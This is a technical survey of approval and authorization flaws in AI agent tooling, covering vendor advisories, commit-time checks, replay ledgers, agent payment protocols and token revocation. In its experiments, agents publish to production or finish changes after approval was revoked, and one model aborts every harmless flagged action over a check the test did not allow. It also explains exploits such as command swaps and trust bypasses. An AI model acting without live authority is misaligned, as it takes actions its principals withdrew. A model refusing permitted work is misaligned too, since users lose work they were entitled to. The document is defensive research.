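OpenClaw's gateway can control several machines, which it calls nodes. Suppose an operator has a test node and a production node, and approves a command that deletes old records on the test node. Before version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw did not tie this approval to a node. A caller could submit the approval with a request to run the same command on the production node. The command would match the approved one, so OpenClaw would run it and delete the old production records.

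This is a resource mismatch, like a refund on ticket 99 under an approval for ticket 42, so checking again that the approval was live would not have helped. According to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), OpenClaw now requires a node's identifier in each such request, stores it with the approval and refuses to run the command on any other node. The same omission remained in file transfers until version 2026.8.1, so a standing permission to transfer files on one node also worked on others.

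The twelve cases of this kind differ mainly in which detail the software left out:

| Detail left out | Advisories | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Where the action takes place | OpenClaw 6x2m, 7jfq, 3mq7; Claude Code q5hj | The action ran on another node or in another directory, or trust in one folder extended to another |
| Arguments, or a command inside a command | Cursor r22h; OpenClaw h3f9, 74gc, 6j27, 6rcp | The approved program ran with other or hidden arguments, or an approved wrapper ran another command |
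| Which program or version | OpenClaw hwpq; Claude Code pq7j | Another program ran, or a plugin fixed at one version loaded a different one |
| Surrounding settings | OpenClaw hjvp | The approved request ran with changed environment variables |

Some approval prompts did not show exactly what would run. Cursor's installation window showed the command for a new MCP server but not its arguments, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025), so even a careful user could not check them. In OpenClaw's hwpq flaw, the software trimmed spaces from the command before showing it and used the trimmed text to identify the approval, but ran the original. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), an attacker could add a space to the end of a program's name to run a different program from the one displayed.

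Claude Code's q5hj flaw resembles the mistake of reading the tenant from an unsigned token. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it runs commands that the project has set to start automatically. It identified the folder's project from a file inside the folder, which it did not validate. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) describes how a malicious project could use this file to point to a folder the victim already trusted, so that its commands would run without Claude Code asking.

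The vendors classified four of the first five flaws as time-of-check to time-of-use errors, but none of the other twelve. A developer who checks only for changes between approval and action would miss most of these flaws.

### One justification for the exact action

Each vendor repaired its flaw by checking one more fact. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule, which he calls commit-time authorization. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that action. A justification has up to five parts:

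| Part | What must be true at that moment | Refund on ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is live and names the whole action | The user approved this refund and has not withdrawn her approval |
| Premises | The facts it rested on still hold | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Steps that had to come first are complete | The warehouse has confirmed the return |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | Ticket 42, refund, $500 |
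| Eligibility | This route may still be used | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the agent's plan |

Every policy must require the grant and the binding. The policy writer decides whether an action also needs the other three facts. The facts may come from different services, since an approval service records withdrawals and a ticket system records versions.

In symbols, let $C$ be the set of justifications on offer for an action. The rule requires

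$$\exists J \in C \text{ such that every required part of } J \text{ holds now.}$$

A careless programmer might implement a weaker version, which requires each part to hold in some justification but not necessarily the same one. The two versions give the same answer when there is only one justification, but with two, the weaker version can authorize an action that nobody currently approves.

### Two approvals that add up to none

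Suppose the ticket system raises a ticket's version number with every edit. A manager approves the refund at version 7 (approval 3). A colleague then notes on the ticket that the customer sent back the wrong goods, which makes it version 8. Another manager reads the note and approves the refund anyway (approval 4). She then changes her mind and revokes approval 4, but nobody has revoked approval 3.

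| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Parts taken from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grant live? | Yes | No, revoked | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Does the premise match the current version, 8? | No, it names 7 | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Result | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. Both facts in the last column are genuine and current, so checking signatures and freshness doesn't help. But the first manager never saw the note about the wrong goods, and the second no longer agrees to the refund.

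To prevent pooling, each service signs its fact with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the checker accepts only facts that share the same identifier. The checker still tries each complete justification in turn, so if the second manager had left approval 4 in place, the refund would go through even though approval 3 is out of date.

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that under a policy with a premise, his model accepts nothing without a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services are honest and never reuse an identifier. If a service signs version 8 as the premise for approval 3, the refund passes again.

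Santos-Grueiro notes that it would be simpler to write the version number into the approval itself. That may be enough for one ticket system. The identifiers are more useful where an approval depends on facts from several services, because the approval service doesn't have to certify all of them. None of the 17 advisories describes pooling, and he tested it only with cases he constructed.

### CommitGate, and approvals on loan

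His program, CommitGate, applies the rule. The agent proposes an action and can pass along identifiers, but it cannot write or alter the evidence. Trusted software collects signed facts from the services that own them, and CommitGate looks for one complete justification. The sink then checks again in the same indivisible step that makes the change.

The second check is essential. In a test on three simulated services, a final check of the resource alone let through nine of twelve unauthorized actions, including every action that lost its authority just after an earlier check had passed. CommitGate with a checking sink stopped all twelve and allowed all twelve authorized actions. A sink that made all the checks itself, without CommitGate, did the same. For a developer who can build such a sink, adding CommitGate mainly provides earlier refusals and clearer error messages.

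Redell's remedy of locking the ticket until the payment is made doesn't stop the user from withdrawing her approval if the approval and the ticket belong to different services. In that case, CommitGate uses a reservation:

1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for this exact refund, with the ticket's version, a short expiry and a number that works once.
2. The sink checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the payment.

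The reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the user withdraws her approval. In a test with a simulated clock, the service issued a reservation at tick 10, set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the sink still accepted the reservation at tick 12. With a ten-second reservation, a payment could still go through at 10:05:08 after the user withdrew her approval at 10:05:00.

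Shorter reservations reduce this delay but cause more failures. When sixteen workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after issuing it. When each worker had a separate program on cloud machines and they worked on different tickets, more than 95% finished in time.

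A competing design called CONTINUITY rechecks the original approval at the sink, so it would refuse the payment at 10:05:08, but it would let an approval given for version 7 take effect on version 8. Another project, BSC-R, built its own version of CommitGate's approach and reported that 44.5% of commits were invalid. Santos-Grueiro objects that this version used a different policy and sink, so the figure may not apply to CommitGate.

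### What agents did when authority changed

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice a withdrawn approval and stop on their own, using five models and 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to simulated services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, after the agent had first prepared or written the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact the approval depended on.

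With two such changes per task, each model had 36 runs in each of three conditions. In the first it received no signal, in the second a notice arrived with the result of the preparation, and in the third it had a tool for asking about the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority and nothing at the sink checked for it:

| Model | Silent change | Notice | Status tool available |
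|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The test's design partly explains the high numbers for silent changes. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools could not reveal the change, so any agent that completed the task broke the rule. In the other 14, rereading the ticket or a similar record would have revealed it. GPT still completed 8 of those 14 without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

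Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface blocked many requests as cyberattacks, a category that also catches harmless security work. Across the study, including runs with no change and runs with a protected sink, it blocked 107 of Fable's 288 attempts. It blocked every attempt at three tasks and none at six others, so the answered runs are not a random sample. Fable acted without authority in 18 of the 36 planned runs with a silent change, including one that the interface later blocked.

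Notices helped every model. Qwen did worst, partly because in 12 of its 15 failures it sent the final change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped much less because an agent has to call it unprompted. GPT called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

A separate test shows why committing few flagged actions doesn't alone prove good judgment. The models saw a flag that marked some records as invalid and had to choose between committing and aborting. GPT committed only 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, citing the need for a further check that the test didn't allow.

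LangChain's approval feature shows the model a ticket, waits for a person to approve the proposed change, and then makes that change without reading the ticket again, so the model has no chance to notice if something changed during the wait. In 23 runs where the owner did change something in that time, LangChain made all 28 proposed changes without authority. In matching runs with CommitGate's checks added, the software refused all 28.

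Task-completion scores can hide these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a published test of agents, and revoked permission just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet all went ahead in every run, and τ-bench gave them full credit because its scoring checks only the final database.

The same study included runs with a protected sink, and no unauthorized change got through. This was guaranteed, because the sink and the program that judged the results applied the same rule. The more informative results are that the sink refused no valid changes in the runs where nothing had been altered, and that some agents found another permitted way forward after a refusal. Such a way existed in 42 runs per model, and GPT found it in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

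### Publishing a bug fix after the owner said no

A longer test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each model fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested its code and published it. In some runs, after the agent had read the approval, the owner revoked permission to publish to production, the version that users get. The agent's instructions were to publish to staging, a separate area for trying out releases, if it lost that permission.

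GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in which their approval was revoked without notice and the publishing service checked only the code's version. In all twelve runs, the agent published to production without permission, and the version it published had passed its tests. When the service also checked the approval, no agent published to production. After the refusal, the agent published to staging in eleven runs and stopped in one. No agent asked about its status before first trying to publish.

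Agents switched to staging eleven times after a refusal, so a refusal need not end an agent's work. But their instructions had named staging as the alternative, and an agent without that instruction might stop or look for a way around the refusal. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps, so we can learn little from their results about how they respond to a refusal.

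### What the checks cost

CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for checking the evidence, and less than 1 millisecond on average to the whole operation, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler checker that used the same evidence and reservations, so these figures leave out the time it takes to make a reservation. Moving the approval and ticket services to separate cloud machines added another 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds.

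Simultaneous changes to the same ticket are a larger problem than speed. When sixteen workers tried to change one ticket at once, only one succeeded. Its change raised the ticket's version number, and the other fifteen held reservations for the old version, so making the reservations last longer could not have helped.

### An earlier attempt to narrow the gap

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* counts only two papers on time-of-check to time-of-use flaws in agents. The first, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), tried three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the external state for changes, and fusing separate tool calls into one. Combined, the three defences reduced the vulnerabilities in the agents' executed runs from 12% to 8%.

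The 12% cannot be compared directly with the 69% to 94% of runs that ended in an unauthorized action after a silent change, because Lilienthal and Hong measured how often vulnerable sequences appeared in agents' work, while Santos-Grueiro forced a change into each run and recorded what the agent did next. Still, the modest improvement from Lilienthal and Hong's defences is a reason to put the final check at the sink. None of those defences would have stopped OpenClaw from running a command on the wrong node, because nothing had changed between the approval and the action.

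### Facts missing from the policy

CommitGate checks only the facts that its policy lists. Santos-Grueiro compared the 17 fixes with his rule and found that 14 check something the rule always requires, such as the node or the arguments. The other three concern the script's contents, the search path and the working directory, which a policy's author must remember to list. The rule would have stopped the rewritten script only if the policy had listed its contents as a premise, and OpenClaw's developers repeatedly overlooked the need to check them.

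Even for the 14 flaws, the rule would work only if the policy fully described the action. If the policy's author forgot that environment variables affect a command, the rule would also allow the changed variables in OpenClaw's hjvp flaw. Santos-Grueiro made this comparison on paper and did not rerun the flawed products with his rule in place.

Approvals that list too much also cause problems. In one LangChain test, the approval covered the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read blocked its action. In another, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket, and a person approved both at version 7. The first change produced version 8, which made the second approval out of date. The protected service refused the second change every time, although the approver might well have wanted both.

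The rule also doesn't limit how many times an agent can use an approval. If the first payment raises the ticket's version, an immediate second payment fails because its premise is out of date. Otherwise, a live approval for $500 on ticket 42 also covers the second payment, unless the policy makes the approval single-use.

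## One approval used twice: the CapLease experiments on retries

A rule that an approval works only once will not prevent a second payment if the software applies the rule to the token instead of the approval. This is how semantic replay happens with the refund on ticket 42:

1. At 10:00 the user approves one refund of $500. The issuer, the service that creates tokens, creates single-use token $z_1$.
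2. At 10:01 the payment service accepts $z_1$, marks it as used and pays. Its reply gets lost.
3. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so it asks the issuer for permission again.
4. The issuer sees that the user approved this refund and creates token $z_2$.
5. At 10:02 the payment service finds that nobody has used $z_2$, and pays again.

Rejecting used tokens stops anyone who presents $z_1$ again, including a thief with a copy. It does not stop $z_2$, which has not been used. The mistake happens in step 4, where the issuer checks that the user approved the refund but not whether an earlier token has used up that approval.

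### What counts as the same approval

The issuer needs a record that stays the same when the token changes. CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, starts from the identity of the action:

$$\sigma = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)$$

It then adds the confirmation event $e_u$ (the recorded act of approving) and the budget $b$ (the number of times the approval allows the action). Together with $\sigma$, these identify one approval, $\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b)$.

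| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| $P_u$ | The user whose permission counts | The user who clicked "approve" |
| $h_c$ | The operation, in a standard form | Refund |
| $h_a$ | All the arguments, in a standard form | $500, ticket 42 |
| $R$ | The target resource | Ticket 42 |
| $e_u$ | The confirmation event | Her click at 10:00 |
| $b$ | The budget | 1 |

The confirmation event lets the user repeat an action on purpose. If she wants to refund another $500 on ticket 42 next week, $\sigma$ is the same, but her new click creates a new $e_u$ and therefore a new approval. The approval screen must not create a new event each time it resends the same question. Otherwise, one click could produce two approvals, and CapLease would honor both.

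Alongside the record, CapLease stores the session, the task, the program carrying out the action, and the versions of the policy and tool description. It checks these before the action runs, but they are not part of the approval's identity. If the session were part of the identity, an agent that restarted in a new session would seem to have a new approval, with a new budget.

### Limits on tokens, calls and payments

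Xu and colleagues require three counts to stay within the budget, whatever the agent does:

$$N_{\text{issue}} \le b, \qquad N_{\text{admit}} \le b, \qquad N_{\text{effect}} \le b$$

$N_{\text{issue}}$ is the number of uses the issuer makes available, $N_{\text{admit}}$ is the number of uses the software lets proceed to execution, and $N_{\text{effect}}$ is the number of effects in the outside world, here refunds paid. In the refund example, all three must be at most one.

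Limiting the first count doesn't limit the other two. Two agents might share a permission, check at the same moment that it is unused, and both go ahead, which breaks the second limit. Or the software might admit one call, crash, and send the call again after restarting, which breaks the third.

### Issued, Prepared and Committed

CapLease keeps its records in a ledger, a database that survives crashes. Each permitted use of an approval is a slot, and a slot moves through three states:

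1. **Issued.** The ledger creates a record for this action and confirmation, with one slot. The agent's software receives a manifest, a copy of the record that nobody can alter undetected. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record and no new slot.
2. **Prepared.** The executor, the program that makes the call, checks the manifest. The ledger then changes the slot from Issued to Prepared in one indivisible step, so only one of several simultaneous requests can succeed. It also computes an idempotency key for the slot.
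3. **Committed.** The executor sends the refund request with the key. The payment service pays and returns a receipt containing the same key. The ledger verifies the receipt and changes the slot to Committed.

The key is $k = H(\nu \parallel j \parallel \text{tool})$, where $H$ is a hash function, $\nu$ identifies the record and $j$ identifies the slot. The model has no part in this calculation, so it can't get a new key by wording its request differently. ScopeGate, by contrast, checked only that a call had a key.

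A crash can interrupt the process at several points. The last column shows whether the user can still stop the refund by revoking her approval.

| Crash happens | Slot after restart | Has the customer been paid? | What happens next | Can revocation still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the ledger creates the record | Issued | No | The executor prepares the slot as usual | Yes |
| After preparation, before the request reaches the payment service | Prepared | No | The executor sends the request with $k$, and the service pays | No |
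| After payment, before the ledger records the receipt | Prepared | Yes | The executor sends the request with $k$, and the service returns the earlier result | No |
| After the ledger records the receipt | Committed | Yes | Nothing; a repeated request finds no slot left | No |

The ledger looks the same after a crash in the second or third row, so the software can't determine whether the customer has the money. In either case, it is right to resend the same request with the same key.

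The ledger also determines whether revocation or preparation comes first. If the user revokes her approval at 10:05 and the slot is still Issued, the refund can't begin. But if the ledger prepared the slot at 10:04 and the executor then crashed before sending anything, the executor can restart at 10:06 and pay the refund even though the user has revoked her approval. CommitGate's reservations have a similar gap, but they expire, whereas the published rules for CapLease set no deadline for resuming a prepared slot.

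An agent can delegate an approval to another agent, but this uses up or reserves part of its own budget. If the budget allows only one refund, the two agents can't both make one. The second agent's permission can be narrower than the original, for example with an earlier expiry, but it can't be for a different action or depend on a different confirmation.

### How often agents ask again

To find out how often agents cause this problem, Xu and colleagues gave agents an uncertain result for each of 282 high-risk actions. They tested each action with four kinds of uncertainty, three families of language model and three random seeds (starting values for the random choices in a run), for a total of $282 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 10{,}152$ runs.

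In 4,036 runs, or 39.8%, the agent made another request equivalent to the first. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. The overall rate varied less between model families, from 36% to 44%.

These rates apply only when something has already gone wrong, so they don't show how often agents in ordinary use would pay twice. Retrying can also be the right decision. If a timeout occurred because the payment failed, the agent should try again. Training agents to retry less would therefore leave some payments unmade, whereas a ledger lets them retry without paying twice.

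The issuer that tracked only token identifiers created a second token in all 4,036 cases, because its design included no record it could use as grounds to refuse. CapLease issued no extra permissions in these cases and still allowed every legitimate first action.

### Systems built for other jobs

Xu and colleagues also compared CapLease with four published systems, using 282 workflows that each included several kinds of failure. Progent lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use and how. PACT tracks where each argument in a call came from and whether that source had the authority to supply it. AIRGuard checks an agent's authority just before the agent acts. SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, lets an agent use a secret such as an API key without holding it.

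The table gives the share of workflows in which each system let the failure happen:

| System | Unauthorized first action | Arguments changed after approval | New token for a used approval | Same token or call used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without a permission check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
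| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figures for Progent, PACT and AIRGuard reflect what these systems check rather than poor design. They decide whether an action is allowed but don't count how often it is carried out, so a second refund on ticket 42 is allowed just like the first. CapLease does limit repeats, but without a separate permission check it will carry out an attacker's refund once.

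SUDP's result needs more care. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe a custodian, a program that stores the user's secrets in encrypted form and makes calls for the agent. A refund would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a refund of $500 on ticket 42.
2. The custodian creates a random value that works once and sends it to the user's device with the proposal.
3. The user reads the proposal and approves it with an authenticator, a protected module that holds her keys. The authenticator signs the proposal together with the random value. It also produces a value from which her device derives the key that unlocks the stored secret.
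4. The custodian marks the random value as used, verifies the signature, decrypts the secret and makes the call. The agent receives only the result.

Yu and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protecting the secret while it is in the custodian's working memory, requires special hardware. A permission, which they call a grant, also states how many times the custodian may act on it, from once to without limit.

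In the test by Xu and colleagues, SUDP produced a second grant from the same confirmation. But Yu and colleagues designed SUDP to require a new signature from the authenticator for each grant, so after a lost reply the user would have to approve a second request. She might well do so, since she may not know that the refund went through, but CapLease would also pay twice if she confirmed twice. The 100% in the table therefore probably overstates the difference between the two systems when a person approves each grant. The figure is more realistic if software signs automatically, and Yu and colleagues do allow the approver to be another agent.

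### A plain ledger works equally well

CapLease combines a database record with a manifest that travels with the request, and either could be preventing the second refund. To separate their effects, Xu and colleagues built a version without the manifest, called Server Ledger. It stores the same records and moves them through the same states, but the executor receives only a reference to the record and asks the server to check each operation.

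Both versions underwent the same tests for each of the 282 actions. Eight workers tried to use one approval at once, a thief tried to use a permission before its owner did, and programs raced to revoke and prepare the same slot. Neither version failed any test, which shows that the manifest wasn't needed to prevent replay. A developer who already has a central authorization server can get this protection by adding a table to its database, without a new token format. Because both versions relied on the same database transactions, their results aren't independent evidence that the design is secure.

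The manifest may still be convenient when separate programs propose, approve and carry out an action, because each can read the limits without querying the server. But it can't replace the ledger because, like any signed token, it doesn't record later payments.

The ledger must be shared, permanent and impossible to roll back. If an administrator restores yesterday's backup after a disk failure, approvals used today become available again. *APEX* (2026), a similar design for agents that pay for access to online services, also marks each token as consumed in a ledger. It claims only partial protection against double settlement, and only on a single machine. Two machines that don't share a record could each accept the same approval.

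Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The three ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and the prototype handled 4,650 operations a second with eight workers.

Xu and colleagues also tested approvals with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. All 1,128 legitimate combinations of action and budget could use their full allowance, so CapLease didn't achieve its results by refusing everything. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when refusals came without a structured explanation, 37 when they came with one, and 55 when agents also used the reason to make a new plan.

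### The payment service must remember the key

The third limit, on actual payments, depends on software outside CapLease. The ledger can ensure that every retry carries the same key, but the payment service has to recognize the key and return the earlier result. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at twelve different points in 12,000 runs, and found no duplicate payments or other effects when the receiving service handled the key this way. When the service ignored the key, duplicates appeared if a crash came after the effect but before the receipt.

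Real services support keys to different degrees. PayPal lets programs attach an identifier to a request and safely retry it, but only while its server stores the identifier, and some of its interfaces don't support identifiers at all. In CapLease, a prepared slot can wait a long time. If the executor crashes after a refund and restarts only after the service has deleted the key, the service will treat the retry as a new request and refund the customer again. The executor should therefore stop retrying before the key expires and ask a person to check.

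### Recognizing the same call and labeling tools correctly

The ledger can give a repeated request its original key only if it can match the request to the earlier call. One call might give the amount as "500" and the other as "500.00 USD", or the arguments might come in a different order. If these differences change $\sigma$, the ledger treats the second call as a new action. CapLease uses rules for each tool to convert equivalent calls to one standard form and rejects calls that remain ambiguous.

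Xu and colleagues tested the rules on 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that didn't, across 27 high-risk tools. Without the rules for each tool, 13.9% of the equivalent pairs went unrecognized. With them, the figure fell to 0.9%, or about three pairs. The rules never treated two different actions as the same, a mistake that could block a legitimate refund or let an approval cover the wrong one. Someone has to write these rules for every new tool, and a tool that takes free text, such as an email, will be harder to write rules for than one that takes an amount and a ticket number.

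The permission check that runs before CapLease depends on accurate labels. In 9,584 security tests, it allowed no unsafe actions when all labels were correct. When Xu and colleagues mislabeled tools that change things as read-only, it allowed 9,302 unsafe actions, or 97%. When they labeled text from outside sources as if the user had written it, it allowed 9,020. When they left out the organization's policy, it allowed only 141.

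Signing the labels helps against an attacker who alters them. In a test with 74 tool descriptions from AgentDojo, 27 of them for high-risk tools, a checker that relied on unsigned labels accepted all 27 after someone had relabeled them as less dangerous. Signed descriptions stopped all 27. But if the developer who signs the description has mistakenly labeled a refund tool as read-only, the wrong label will still pass the signature check.

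### A second payment through x402

Payment protocols for agents face the same problem with real money. The x402 protocol lets a program pay for something on the web as part of requesting it. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites x402's figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period.

Suppose an agent wants to buy a market report for $5. The seller's server rejects the first request with HTTP status code 402 ("Payment Required") and sends its payment terms. The agent's wallet then signs an authorization, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached. In version 1 of the x402 specification, the authorization lists the payer, recipient, amount, start and end times, and a nonce, which is a random 32-byte value meant to prevent replay.

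USDC is a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The program that controls its transfers keeps a list of used nonces, according to Avalanche, a blockchain network that supports x402. If the agent sends the same authorization twice, the program finds the nonce on its list and refuses the second transfer. But if the reply gets lost and the agent starts the purchase again, its wallet signs a new authorization with a new nonce. Nothing on the list connects the two authorizations, so the second transfer goes through and the agent pays $10 for one report. The nonce therefore has the same limitation as a single-use token.

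x402 offers an optional extension called Payment-Identifier, with which a client can retry a request without paying twice. For this to work, the seller has to support it and the agent's software has to use the same identifier for both attempts. Version 2 of the x402 specification leaves the client's budget outside its scope, so a developer who wants to enforce "buy this report once" has to add a record like CapLease's to the wallet or the software around it.

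### A second purchase through AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records more of what the user wanted. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed permissions called mandates. If the user is present, she signs a closed mandate, which identifies one checkout by its fingerprint. A second checkout has a different fingerprint, so it needs another signature.

If she won't be present, she signs an open mandate that sets conditions in advance. In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the mandate allows the purchase of one pair of limited-edition sneakers from a named shop within an hour. The agent finds a suitable checkout and signs the closed mandate itself. If the purchase succeeds but the receipt gets lost, the agent could ask the shop for a new checkout and sign a second closed mandate under the same open one. The second checkout would meet the same conditions, because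 it also contains one pair of the sneakers.

AP2 requires the shop to verify the chain of signatures, confirm that the closed mandate matches the checkout and compare the checkout with the user's conditions, but not to check for earlier purchases under the same open mandate. Instead, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. After a successful purchase, the agent is also responsible for narrowing the open mandate or not using it again.

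An agent that follows this rule won't buy a second pair. But if it gets no receipt, it can't try again and has to find out what happened some other way. More seriously, AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, yet relies on it here to limit its own spending. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) warns that retries, parallel calls and delegation undermine the assumption that an agent uses an authorization exactly once. It would be better for the credential provider, which checks the payment mandate before releasing the means of payment, to count uses. It could record each open mandate as used, which would work even if the second order went to a different shop.

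Jiang and colleagues found related problems in two other payment protocols. They used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of events that break a stated rule. In the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, a session in the model could count the same request twice if the response was lost. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, requires an idempotency key in its ordinary web interface but not in its MCP version. In the model, replaying an MCP request without the key could repeat the payment and the order. These results apply to the specifications, and a company's software may have additional checks.

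Another CapLease test of the Machine Payments Protocol reproduced a case in which the server accepted a payment and then failed to deliver what the client had bought. A client that started over paid twice, while one that asked for delivery again with its original payment credential paid only once.

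## Revocations that were recorded but not enforced

CapLease keeps revocations and payments in one ledger, so it can determine which came first. In most systems, the authorization server records the revocation and a different service accepts the token. When the user withdraws her approval at 10:05 for the refund on ticket 42, the authorization server can record this immediately. But the refund stops only if the payment service, or a gateway in front of it, refuses the call at 10:06.

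### How a revocation reaches the payment service

The slowest method is to wait for the token to expire. A one-hour token issued at 10:00 expires at 11:00, 55 minutes after the user withdrew her approval. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) mentions short-lived tokens as one way to limit this delay. The agent's software renews them with a refresh token, and the authorization server refuses the next renewal after a revocation. Five-minute tokens would end the agent's access by 10:10, but the software would have to renew them twelve times an hour instead of once.

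The payment service can instead query the authorization server whenever it receives a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this query. The payment service sends the token, and the reply contains an `active` field that is true or false. Like Redell's forwarder, this check stops the first call after 10:05, but it adds a network exchange to every call.

Richer allows the payment service to store replies until the token expires, but warns that the service may accept a revoked token while it relies on a stored reply. If the service queried at 10:04:50 and stores replies for a minute, it could still pay the refund at 10:05:49, even if the token was revoked in between. He suggests that highly sensitive services not store replies at all.

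To revoke a token, the agent's software sends it to the authorization server along with the software's own credentials. The server checks that it issued the token to that software, invalidates the token and replies with HTTP status code 200 (success). Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. If a server can revoke only refresh tokens, revoking one stops renewals, but the current access token keeps working until it expires.

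The server's 200 reply is also weaker evidence of revocation than it appears. The server sends the same reply if the token was invalid to begin with, so a client that sends the wrong string by mistake will appear to have succeeded. The reply also reflects only the authorization server's own record, which a payment service that checks tokens by signature alone never consults. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that revoking such a token immediately would require communication between the two servers, for which no standard existed.

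In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online identity, approved the final versions of the Shared Signals Framework (SSF) and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) (OpenID Foundation, 2025). In *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, Tulshibagwale (2025) explains that SSF covers how a transmitter and a receiver set up a stream of signed security events, and CAEP defines particular events to send over it.

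A transmitter can send a `session-revoked` event when it ends a login session. A sample event in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) identifies the sender, the intended receiver and the session. It also gives the time of the revocation and the time the sender issued the event, which are 168 seconds apart. These values are made up, but a receiver could use the revocation time in a real event to search for calls it accepted after the revocation and before the event arrived.

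*Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, describes push delivery, in which the transmitter sends the event and the receiver's HTTP response reports whether the transmission succeeded. In their companion specification, *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, the receiver asks for waiting events. Either way, a revocation takes a few messages instead of one for each call. But a successful transmission doesn't mean that the receiver has cut off anyone's access.

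| Method | When the payment service starts to refuse | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, expiry only | 11:00 | One renewal an hour |
| Five-minute token, expiry only | By 10:10 | Twelve renewals an hour |
| Query on every call | 10:05 | One network exchange per call |
| Query, with replies stored for a minute | By 10:06 | Up to one exchange a minute for each token |
| Revocation request, token checked by signature | 11:00 | One request |
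| Revocation request, token checked by query | 10:05 | One request, plus the queries |
| Pushed event | When the service receives it and acts on it, otherwise 11:00 | A message to each receiver, and software to act on it |

### Speed times lifetime

A delay of a minute does little harm if a person is clicking buttons, but an agent can make thousands of calls in that time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses this as a limit on $D$, the number of calls an agent can make after revocation:

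$$D \le v \cdot \text{TTL}$$

Here $v$ is the agent's speed in calls per tick, the unit of time in his simulation, and TTL ("time to live") is the token's lifetime. At 100 calls per tick, a 60-tick token allows $100 \times 60 = 6{,}000$ calls. If a tick is one second, the 24-hour lifetime of Microsoft's actor tokens would allow 8.64 million calls at that speed.

Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated a sales agent working at this speed whose permission is revoked at the very start. He compared four strategies:

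| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Calculation | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token lasts 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | The agent checks every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice | The notice takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Execution count | The agent must renew after 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

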